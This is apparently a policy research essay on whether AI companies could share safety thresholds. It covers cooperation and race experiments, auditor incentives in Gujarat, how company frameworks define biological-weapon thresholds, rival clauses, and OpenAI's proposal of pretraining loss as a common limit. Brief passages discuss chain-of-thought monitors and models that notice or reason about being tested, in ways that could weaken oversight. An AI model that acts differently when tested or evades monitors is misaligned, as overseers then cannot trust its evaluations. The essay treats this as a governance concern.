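Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range w chips wide, one more chip within the range reduces the chance of a catastrophe by 1/w. With a loss of X, a price of c per expensive chip and a return of b to the buyer, the chip is worth buying if X/w + b ≥ c, or

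w ≤ X/(c − b).

In this game that is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Cooperation should therefore be possible when the range is 10 chips wide and fail when it is 20 wide. The results for 500 students, with ten groups in each row, were close to this:

| Threshold | Value to the buyer of a €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
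| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the last chip | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145-to-155 game, the six groups that fell short still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping catastrophe. In the 140-to-160 game, every group suffered it. Cooperation partly survived when the uncertainty was about 3 percent either side of 150, but collapsed when it was about 7 percent. The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results closely enough to appear to be the same games, so the new evidence is in the middle three rows.

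There is no reason to expect the same percentages for AI companies, but the formula shows that doubling the loss to each player doubles the uncertainty under which players can still cooperate. A company that would bear only a small part of the harm from its model has a small X, so fear of a catastrophe would restrain it only if the threshold were known very precisely. Fines and legal liability would raise X.

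A vague threshold may still be better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes experimental evidence that groups cooperate more when facing an uncertain threshold than when facing no threshold. In the 2012 game with an uncertain threshold, 36 percent of the students bought exactly ten chips, the number available at the low price, and 30 percent bought none. If companies behaved similarly, a vaguely worded threshold would lead many of them to adopt cheap safeguards but would seldom lead them to delay a release. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some studies found that groups did better when they knew how likely each possible threshold was, and others found no significant difference.

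In the chip game, the danger point was also the groups' natural target, but for AI the two are different. Nobody knows at what level of capability a catastrophe becomes likely, but companies can define as precisely as they like the level at which they have agreed to act. A precise threshold would not be enough to keep them from ignoring it, however. The students kept to 150 because they would each lose €15 at 149, whereas a company that ignores a written threshold may lose nothing unless the agreement includes a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg make a similar point about the climate and suggest copying the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-damaging chemicals, which restricted trade with countries that didn't take part.

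Testing models would bring back some of the uncertainty. Ten attempts at a simulated cyberattack leave a model's true success rate very unclear, so a company near the threshold might not know which side it is on. The threshold in the game was also fixed, whereas Anthropic has already reworded one of its thresholds.

The students also differed from AI companies in ways that make the results hard to apply to them. The students were anonymous, played only one round for money, and couldn't lose their own money. AI companies know each other and deal with each other again with every new model, which should help them cooperate, but they have far more to gain from breaking an agreement. A student could also make up for someone else's shortfall by buying extra chips, but a careful AI company can't undo a rival's release of a dangerous model.

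### Races with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* adds a reward for beating the other player, which the chip game lacked. Between June 2024 and July 2025, about 340 paid online participants completed a race in pairs, each playing a company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. When the race ended, the player in front won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of losing everything was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, which stayed the same throughout a race.

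In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each if the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 if it was 60 percent, and 7 if it was 90 percent. But a player who chose Unsafe once against an always-safe rival would win the whole prize and could expect about 99 units, even with the maximum risk at 90 percent.

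Participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers' evolutionary model, in which strategies that earn more become more common, had predicted a far larger response to risk. At its main setting, it predicted that participants would choose Unsafe 99 percent of the time at a 10 percent risk, 98 percent at 60 and 2 percent at 90. Before the experiment, the researchers had registered the hypothesis that players would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, but the results did not support it. Nor did the results support their hypothesis that people's attitudes to risk, measured by their choice among six gambles, would influence how often they chose Unsafe. The difference between 64 and 56 percent is uncertain because the researchers added the 10 percent condition later and recruited a different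 mix of people for it. South Africans made up 69 percent of participants in that condition and 23 percent in the 60 percent condition.

The rival's previous choice seemed to matter more. In the simplest analysis of this effect, the odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance in an analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless overall. The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. That effect was statistically significant in only one of the four main analyses that included race position, and in the two simpler ones the players in front were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers looked for both effects only after their original hypotheses had failed.

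This modestly supports the idea that companies copy each other's carelessness. It doesn't show that a shared threshold would stop them, since the players had no agreement to keep and no way to communicate. An unsafe choice also endangered only the player who made it, while an unsafe AI model could harm everyone. The researchers suggest testing monitoring, commitments and coordinated slowdowns next, which would bear much more directly on shared thresholds.

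Language models cost less than human players but are poor substitutes for them. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, the models' average rate of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. Most of the models also tended to repeat a few patterns of play, while the human players showed all eleven patterns the researchers identified. A smaller model, tested separately, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time. A simulated race between such models could look plausible and still be of little use for predicting how people would behave.

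*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and technology companies developing advanced AI. In at least ten sessions, most of the participants worked in AI development or governance. The facilitators recalled that companies generally raced, and that they stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Deception was common even when teams had agreed to slow down. This resembles the understatement that worries critics of self-policing, but it is weak evidence. The three facilitators had helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and then wrote the paper. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and many players were already interested in AI risk.

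### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the chip game and the online race, a computer counted every chip and step, so players couldn't lie about them. AI companies can misreport their test results, and hiring an outside inspector may not prevent this if the inspector depends on the company for work. A large field experiment in Gujarat, India, measured the effect of this dependence.

Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for two years. They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

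Under the old system's rules, an auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

When independent engineers measured pollution at the same places, they found that 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. For particulates from boiler chimneys, the auditors reported that 7 percent of plants were over the limit, but the engineers found that 59 percent were. The auditors also put 73 percent of plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, while the engineers found only 19 percent in that range.

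Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to the plants in the new system and paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the plant had not chosen them. The improvement therefore came from better incentives rather than more honest auditors. The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments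 had an effect of their own.

Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system about six months after the last audits. Much of this drop came from the dirtiest plants, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an honest report was riskiest for those plants.

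Every plant in the experiment faced numerical limits it hadn't set, and auditors still misreported when the plants hired them. A shared threshold for AI could fail the same way if each company chose and paid its own external evaluator. A company that tests its own model has at least as much reason as a hired evaluator to prefer a reassuring answer.

The repeat checks would be harder to copy. Two teams measuring the same chimney with the same instruments can expect similar results, but two competent teams testing an AI model may disagree because one worked harder to draw out its abilities. Bonuses for agreement, like those the auditors received, could then reward both teams for shallow testing. It might be better to pay the second team for finding abilities that the first had missed. The researchers also had enough readings from hundreds of plants to see a suspicious cluster just under the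 limit, whereas a few frontier developers with a few models each would not produce enough results to reveal one.

Gujarat's regulator could also act on an honest report. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants at least once. An evaluator that can only publish its findings can't impose comparable penalties, so the fall in pollution is a less reliable guide for AI than the fall in false reports.

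## How the companies' written thresholds differ

Every plant in the Gujarat experiment faced numerical limits, so an engineer with the right instruments could show that an auditor's report was false. AI companies share no such limits, and each has written its own thresholds, mostly in words. Two companies could therefore test the same model honestly and reach opposite conclusions about it.

### One threat in five documents

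Nearly all the safety frameworks cover help with biological weapons, so it is a good threat to compare. The table gives each company's threshold for it, or the lowest if there are several. Anthropic's wording dates from July 2026 and OpenAI's from April 2025. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, much of which goes back to 2023. But the company was still applying the published thresholds on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the highest one for cyberattacks. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI follow the versions METR compared in December 2025.

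| Company | Who gets the help | Compared with | How the company judges | What a crossing requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | No baseline stated | A written risk assessment, with no fixed test | Filters, access checks and security at least as strong as those of May 2025 |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | Capability tests, which company leaders interpret | Safeguards before release, and security controls during development |
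| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Extra expected harm in reference scenarios | Safeguards, with conditions for halting release and development |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Existing tools, including rivals' models | Whether the model makes a threat scenario newly possible | Safeguards, and at the critical level a halt to development if they fail |
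| xAI | Malicious users in general | A set score | Benchmarks | Safeguards, with conditions for halting release but not development |

OpenAI and Anthropic define the user by skill, while Google DeepMind's wording refers to resources. Google DeepMind could therefore classify a rich amateur or a virologist with no money differently than OpenAI would.

The companies' thresholds also differ in the severity of harm they cover. Meta's lowest biological threshold covers known weapons of medium impact, whereas Anthropic's requires serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's separate threshold for novel weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), developers have no common numerical definition of a severe harm. The British government's register of national risks, which the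 Forum cites, counts an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people.

xAI relies more on numbers than the other four. A draft of its framework, which METR quoted in March 2025, proposed benchmarks for both the dangerous knowledge of its model Grok and the model's resistance to harmful requests. Outsiders can check a score much more easily than a phrase like "significantly help". But a model may refuse requests reliably and still have the knowledge, and sooner or later someone may find a way around the refusals. The later version is also loosely worded, since it sets out thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize".

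### One model, opposite verdicts

Suppose a company gives novices a long laboratory task that stands in for making a known pathogen. In this invented example, 4 percent succeed with the tools of 2021, 18 percent with the best AI models that rivals have already released, and 20 percent with the company's new model.

OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline. Against that baseline, the new model makes a novice five times as likely to succeed, which is clearly meaningful help, so the model is over OpenAI's threshold. Meta looks for outcomes that are "net new", meaning that people could not already achieve them with existing tools or other companies' models. By that comparison, the same model raises the novice's chance of success only from 18 to 20 percent, so it is under Meta's threshold. Amazon and Microsoft also compare their models with what is publicly available.

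Under Google DeepMind's wording, whether a model crosses the threshold depends on the weapon. If someone attempts an attack once every ten years, and the model raises a novice's chance of success from 4 percent without generative AI to 20 percent, it adds 0.1 × 0.16, or 0.016, successful attacks a year. That is an average of 16 extra deaths a year for a weapon that would kill 1,000 people, and 16,000 for one that would kill a million. Google DeepMind calls its threshold a capability level, but the wording is close to a risk threshold. To apply it, the company would have to estimate quantities that other researchers have found too uncertain to quantify.

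Anthropic's verdict on the new model would depend on a comparison that its policy no longer specifies. In the October 2024 version, the company compared a person who had full access to the model with one who had only the online resources of 2023, assuming funding and up to a year of work. The new model would probably have crossed that threshold. The July 2026 version has no baseline for known weapons, though a footnote to the threshold for novel weapons refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

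Meta's framework can also be the stricter one. It covers a model that helps trained biologists produce a known and very dangerous agent but does little for novices. OpenAI's High threshold covers only help to novices, and its Critical threshold covers only help with novel agents or production without human intervention. Anthropic's thresholds leave much the same gap. OpenAI's earlier framework had a medium level for helping experts with known threats, and the company placed its o1-preview model there. Models that help mainly experts are probably rare, because what helps an expert will often help a beginner too, but the example shows that no company's wording is the strictest in every case.

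None of the companies in these examples has understated anything, but the differences would help a company that wanted to. It could defend a lenient verdict by pointing to a respectable competitor that uses the same baseline.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Most of the disagreement in the laboratory example came from using different baselines. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes static historical standards, which a company fixes at one date, from marginal risk assessments, in which a company assesses what its model adds to what is already possible. A marginal baseline rises whenever a rival releases a better model.

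There is a reasonable case for letting the baseline move. If anyone can already download a model with a certain ability, a company that withholds the same ability prevents little harm and loses customers. The threat also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, such as cheaper laboratory equipment, and a comparison with 2021 or 2023 leaves those changes out.

A moving baseline allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose novices start with a 5 percent chance of success, companies treat a rise of 5 percentage points as significant, and each new model from any company adds 2 points. With a fixed baseline, the third model crosses the threshold by raising the novices' success rate to 11 percent. If the baseline moves with each release, no model crosses the threshold. After ten releases, novices succeed 25 percent of the time, yet every company can truthfully report that its own model made no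 significant difference. One irresponsible developer can speed this up by releasing a dangerous model, which raises the baseline for everyone else.

A fixed baseline avoids this but becomes less useful over time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) accepts that a set year keeps the standard from shifting but doubts that it will remain useful in the long term. Once models are far beyond anything available in 2021, every new one crosses the threshold, so the threshold no longer distinguishes a slightly dangerous model from a very dangerous one. The comparison also becomes harder to run, because testers would have to keep novices from using five years of AI tools and web pages written with them.

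In 2025 Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to judge whether a model was dangerous without safeguards, and allowed itself to consider rivals only when deciding which safeguards to require. This helps honest reporting because the company has to declare that its model has crossed the threshold before it can argue that the model adds little to the danger, and outsiders can then judge the argument. The Forum suggests instead that developers commit to standards as strict as the industry's current baseline and share enough information about their safeguards to make that possible. Such a commitment would stop one company's standards from falling below the rest, but it wouldn't stop all the companies from lowering their standards together.

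### Rival clauses

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safeguard requirements if another developer has released a system with similar capabilities but without comparable protections. To do so, according to the Forum's summary, OpenAI must be able to verify the release, "rigorously confirm" that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

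Google and Anthropic had their own versions in mid-2025. Google wrote that its adoption of the measures in its framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, since their "social value is significantly reduced if not broadly applied". It could also lower security for a model if widely available models were at least as capable and had not "demonstrably" contributed to severe risks. That condition is easy to meet, because a model's contribution to an attack may take years to prove, or may never be proved. Anthropic's clause could apply earlier than OpenAI's, before a rival had released anything. The rival only had to be on track to pass a threshold soon without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised in that case to remain more careful than the rival and to press for regulation.

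The main argument for these clauses is that safeguards require money and computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. If customers move to a competitor without such safeguards, the careful company loses business and the public is no safer. A clause with published conditions is also more honest than an absolute promise that the company would quietly break under pressure.

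In models of repeated competition, the threat of ending an agreement sustains cooperation because both companies want the agreement to survive. A rival clause slightly resembles that threat, but a developer that never promised anything has no reason to care whether OpenAI keeps its own promises, so the clause harms the public without deterring the rival.

OpenAI's clause also gives the least careful company a great deal of influence. OpenAI promises to remain more protective than the rival, but this only requires it to keep its safeguards somewhere above that company's level. If several developers have similar clauses, one careless release could free all of them from their usual requirements.

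OpenAI might find it hard to tell whether the conditions hold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the April 2025 version, found it very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse had to provide. Without some measure of that assurance, it is difficult to show that one company's safeguards are better than another's. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. If so, it often won't know whether a rival's protections are comparable either, and it could rely on a guess that suits its commercial interests instead of on evidence.

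The same statement is some evidence that a company can be careful without such knowledge. OpenAI reported that in September it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". It concluded that the industry needs shared standards so that careful developers aren't at a disadvantage, and proposed basing them partly on how well models predict text.

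### What Anthropic promises alone

In February 2026, Anthropic changed how much its safety commitments depend on what rivals do. In May 2025 it had summarised its previous policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. That commitment did not depend on competitors' actions, except in the clause about rivals without equivalent safeguards. The new policy lists two sets of measures for each threshold, and Anthropic commits only to planning for one of them regardless of what other companies do.

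| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as those of May 2025 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Extend equally strong safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers on specific threats | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security near level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND |
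| Automated research in AI and other key fields | Do ambitious security research, log critical AI development, test the models' alignment and publish an externally reviewed risk report | Make the argument for state-backed attackers too, and for the developer's own staff, including the chief executive |

For known weapons, the split between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it plans to do itself makes little practical difference, because the company expects to meet its own recommendation, though it gives no guarantee. The gap is wider for novel weapons, where Anthropic recommends that the industry protect models against well-funded attackers, but its own plan doesn't include the level of security this would probably require.

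Anthropic's policy still contains promises that depend on rivals, but most of them now apply when rivals are careful rather than careless. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay its own models until its safeguards are at least as good. It will also delay if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, for as long as the lead lasts. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

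These promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which here means models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model that crosses only a biological threshold doesn't trigger them. The promises cover a clear lead and an industry in which every competitor is careful, but not a close race with at least one careless company, where the models of competition predict the most danger. In that situation the policy leaves the decision to Anthropic, which writes that it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

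Anthropic's policy makes risk creep visible but doesn't prevent it. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If it judges the industry's risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If its small contribution is a major part of the argument for going ahead, the risk report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

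Anthropic's main reason for the change is its fear that the least careful developers would set the pace if careful ones paused. Its February 2026 announcement also describes problems from two and a half years under the old policy. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce agreement about the danger and persuade governments and other developers to act. Instead it reached a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. Meanwhile, governments became more interested in competitiveness. A single company also could not provide some of the protections that future models might need. RAND's highest level of security, for example, is aimed at the most capable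 state attackers, and RAND considered it not currently possible.

GovAI reports another justification, which is that Anthropic's old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Any threshold with serious consequences creates this incentive, including a shared one. If an industry attached a long delay to a common threshold, every member would have a stronger reason to find that its model fell just short, and the industry would need better detection to compensate.

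A critic can accept that problem and still object to Anthropic's solution. The company made declarations easier partly by attaching fewer consequences to them. It feared that careful developers would pause while others raced ahead, but by its own account this had not yet happened, so it withdrew the promise before finding out whether it could keep it. Any developer that considers itself more responsible than its rivals, which may be all of them, could make the same argument, and none would pause if they all thought it dangerous to leave the field to the others. OpenAI's pause in September also shows that a leading company can stop some work alone, at least for a while. Anthropic could reply that a short pause is little evidence that a company could wait for years, which is how long some of the safeguards might take.

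Frequent changes to the text also make a shared threshold difficult. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. It reworded the threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July, when it decided that a dramatic boost from AI tools would not count if overall progress was steady or slowing. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might continue instead of accelerating. If competitors had adopted the February wording, their threshold would have differed from Anthropic's by the summer. An agreement would need a rule about who can change the text and when, and probably a ban on changing it after a model has come close to the threshold.

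### What the documents have in common

The frameworks became somewhat more alike during 2025. METR compared the same twelve companies' frameworks in March and December. By December, one more company had added conditions for halting deployment, and one more had added conditions for halting development. All twelve had some form of internal or external accountability, up from ten in March. The number with capability thresholds did not change.

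Elicitation was the least common element in December. Only seven policies stated an intention to do it fully, the same number as in March, and xAI's was not among them. METR counts whether an element is present, not how demanding it is, so Anthropic's detailed procedures and another company's brief statement of intent can count equally.

The Frontier Model Forum found closer agreement on biological weapons. Its members in mid-2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI. The Forum found that its members' frameworks used slight variations on one threshold, which a model reaches if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. As an industry association, the Forum has some interest in presenting its members as being in agreement.

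Still, the Forum has no common definition of "significant", and it warns that this may make safety benchmarks hard to compare across companies. The right baseline is also unsettled, and members fully agree only about the importance of measuring help to people with little skill. Because no single test is decisive, the Forum sensibly advises developers to combine several kinds of evidence, such as biology exams, trials with novices and attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model. But it doesn't know which combination is enough, so two companies with identical wording and identical results could weigh those results differently.

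The companies' frameworks also share a general structure. The Forum's members all cover at least two of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. When a model crosses a threshold, their frameworks typically call for a second decision about whether the risk remaining with safeguards in place is acceptable. Companies could therefore agree that a model has crossed a threshold but disagree about whether it is fit for release with safeguards.

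### What experts want from thresholds

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts how thresholds should work. The researchers, from GovAI, the University of Oxford and the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries), invited 379 people in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Most invitees belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were AI researchers outside it. Academia, government, business and civil society each accounted for between a fifth and about a quarter of the respondents who gave their sector. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

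| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set them now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The respondents rejected self-policing more firmly than anything else in the survey, but they didn't want governments to take over completely. They generally favoured thresholds set by several kinds of stakeholder. They also tended to agree that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold.

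Most of the independent experts thought that a company should disclose publicly when its system exceeds a threshold and inform its board, the government or an independent public body. They agreed much less about what the company should do next. One of the most divisive questions was whether capability thresholds should determine if development pauses.

Private-sector respondents were less supportive of requiring a company to notify an independent public body when it exceeds a capability threshold. They gave the statement an average score of 0.5, compared with 1.33 among everyone else. The comparison is less reliable than the survey's size suggests, because it seems to be based on only about 12 people from the private sector and 33 from elsewhere. The published averages for the private sector are all multiples of one twelfth, and those for the others are multiples of one thirty-third.

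Schuett and colleagues warn that the survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable by asking how they should work. Because the survey measures opinion, it also can't show how often conflicts of interest affect a company's judgement. The frameworks can't show this either, because they record what companies promised, not what they did. For example, when Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced some of the tests the policy specified.

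## Whether one yardstick can compare models from different companies

A measure that every company calculated the same way would leave less room for interpretation than their written thresholds. OpenAI proposed such a measure in November 2026, and Anthropic argued in December that a limit based on that measure alone would stop the wrong models.

### How well a model predicts text

A developer usually trains a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks such as writing code. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins.

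To calculate it, testers take text that the model hasn't seen and record the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens, the loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that assigned probability 1 to every correct token would have a loss, L, of 0. Perplexity is e^L, so researchers also call L log-perplexity.

Suppose a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 0.22, 2.30 and 0.11. They add up to 3.32, so the average loss per token is 0.83 and the perplexity is 2.3, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. Most of the loss comes from the third token, which the model gave a probability of only 0.1.

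Companies split text into tokens differently, which changes the loss per token. Suppose a second company's model assigns the same passage the same probability but splits it into six tokens instead of four. The total loss is still 3.32, but dividing by six gives 0.55 per token. This makes the second model seem much better than the first, although both predict the passage equally well.

One solution is to divide by the passage's length in bytes, the units computers store text in. If the passage is 20 bytes long, both models score 0.24 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested this measure for comparisons between companies, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

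A model's score in bits per byte still depends on the text used to test it. Routine computer code is easier to predict than poetry, and a model does best on text similar to its training data. OpenAI measures its models on its own internal code. GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, would do badly on that code because of what they were trained on, so their scores would be a poor guide to their general ability.

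Microsoft has made one direct comparison with OpenAI. OpenAI let it use the same test text, and the two companies already split text into tokens the same way. Suleyman called this access to the text a special case. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Even this comparison may not be entirely fair, since a model trained on other code by OpenAI's engineers would have an advantage unrelated to its general ability.

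### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026. He argues that new abilities emerge mainly as models get better at prediction, often unexpectedly. The table gives his figures and the typical probability each loss implies for the correct token, assuming the usual natural logarithms.

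| Loss | Model | What Pachocki associates with it | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| About 0.76 | A more recent model | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | None yet | Further transformative abilities, not yet known | 50 to 51% |

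These small changes in prediction came with large changes in ability. Pachocki admits that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a guess about where serious danger begins. Unlike the thresholds in the safety frameworks, it would apply before anyone knew what the new danger was.

Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits, based on loss and other measurements. They would not go past a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current checks to work less well as loss falls, and models to notice more often when they are being tested.

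Companies would also need to agree on how to tell whether they had reached the milestone, which may be harder than measuring loss. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reasoned about what a test was for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though one would expect the opposite if they were trying to look good in tests. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models. But a ranking does not show whether monitoring is good enough, which companies have to know to tell whether they have reached the milestone.

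Pachocki lists four weaknesses of his own measure. Companies use different test texts and training data, which makes their results hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It also misses advances made outside pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning, which greatly improves a model's abilities without reducing its loss. Finally, nobody knows what loss a perfect model would achieve.

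This unknown minimum makes it hard to space limits sensibly. If it is 0.60 for OpenAI's code, a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38 percent of the avoidable error (0.06 of 0.16). If it is 0.40, the same fall removes only 17 percent. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence near the minimum, so equally spaced limits could allow increasingly large jumps in ability.

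Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, included the idea in a broader proposal on 30 November. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises the proposal's two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and that these limits can change as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. Altman and Brockman favour basing these thresholds on perplexity alongside other evaluations, and want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the models.

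Neither principle specifies who would verify a company's figures, who would judge its safeguards, or what would happen if it exceeded a limit. The proposal calls for consistent application but also says that interpreting the standards will require "some degree of judgment", in a passage quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. If each company uses its own judgement, it will still be policing itself, though against a shared threshold. Altman himself called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

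### How quickly loss is falling

Companies may have little time to settle those details. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for METR and finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The Chinese technology publication 机器之心 gives METR's range for the increase as roughly 4 to 10 times (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

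OpenAI's best internal model in November had a loss of 0.732. At the recent pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the earlier pace, reaching these levels would take until 2028 or 2029. So the companies might have only a few months to agree on a limit in Pachocki's window before one of them reached it.

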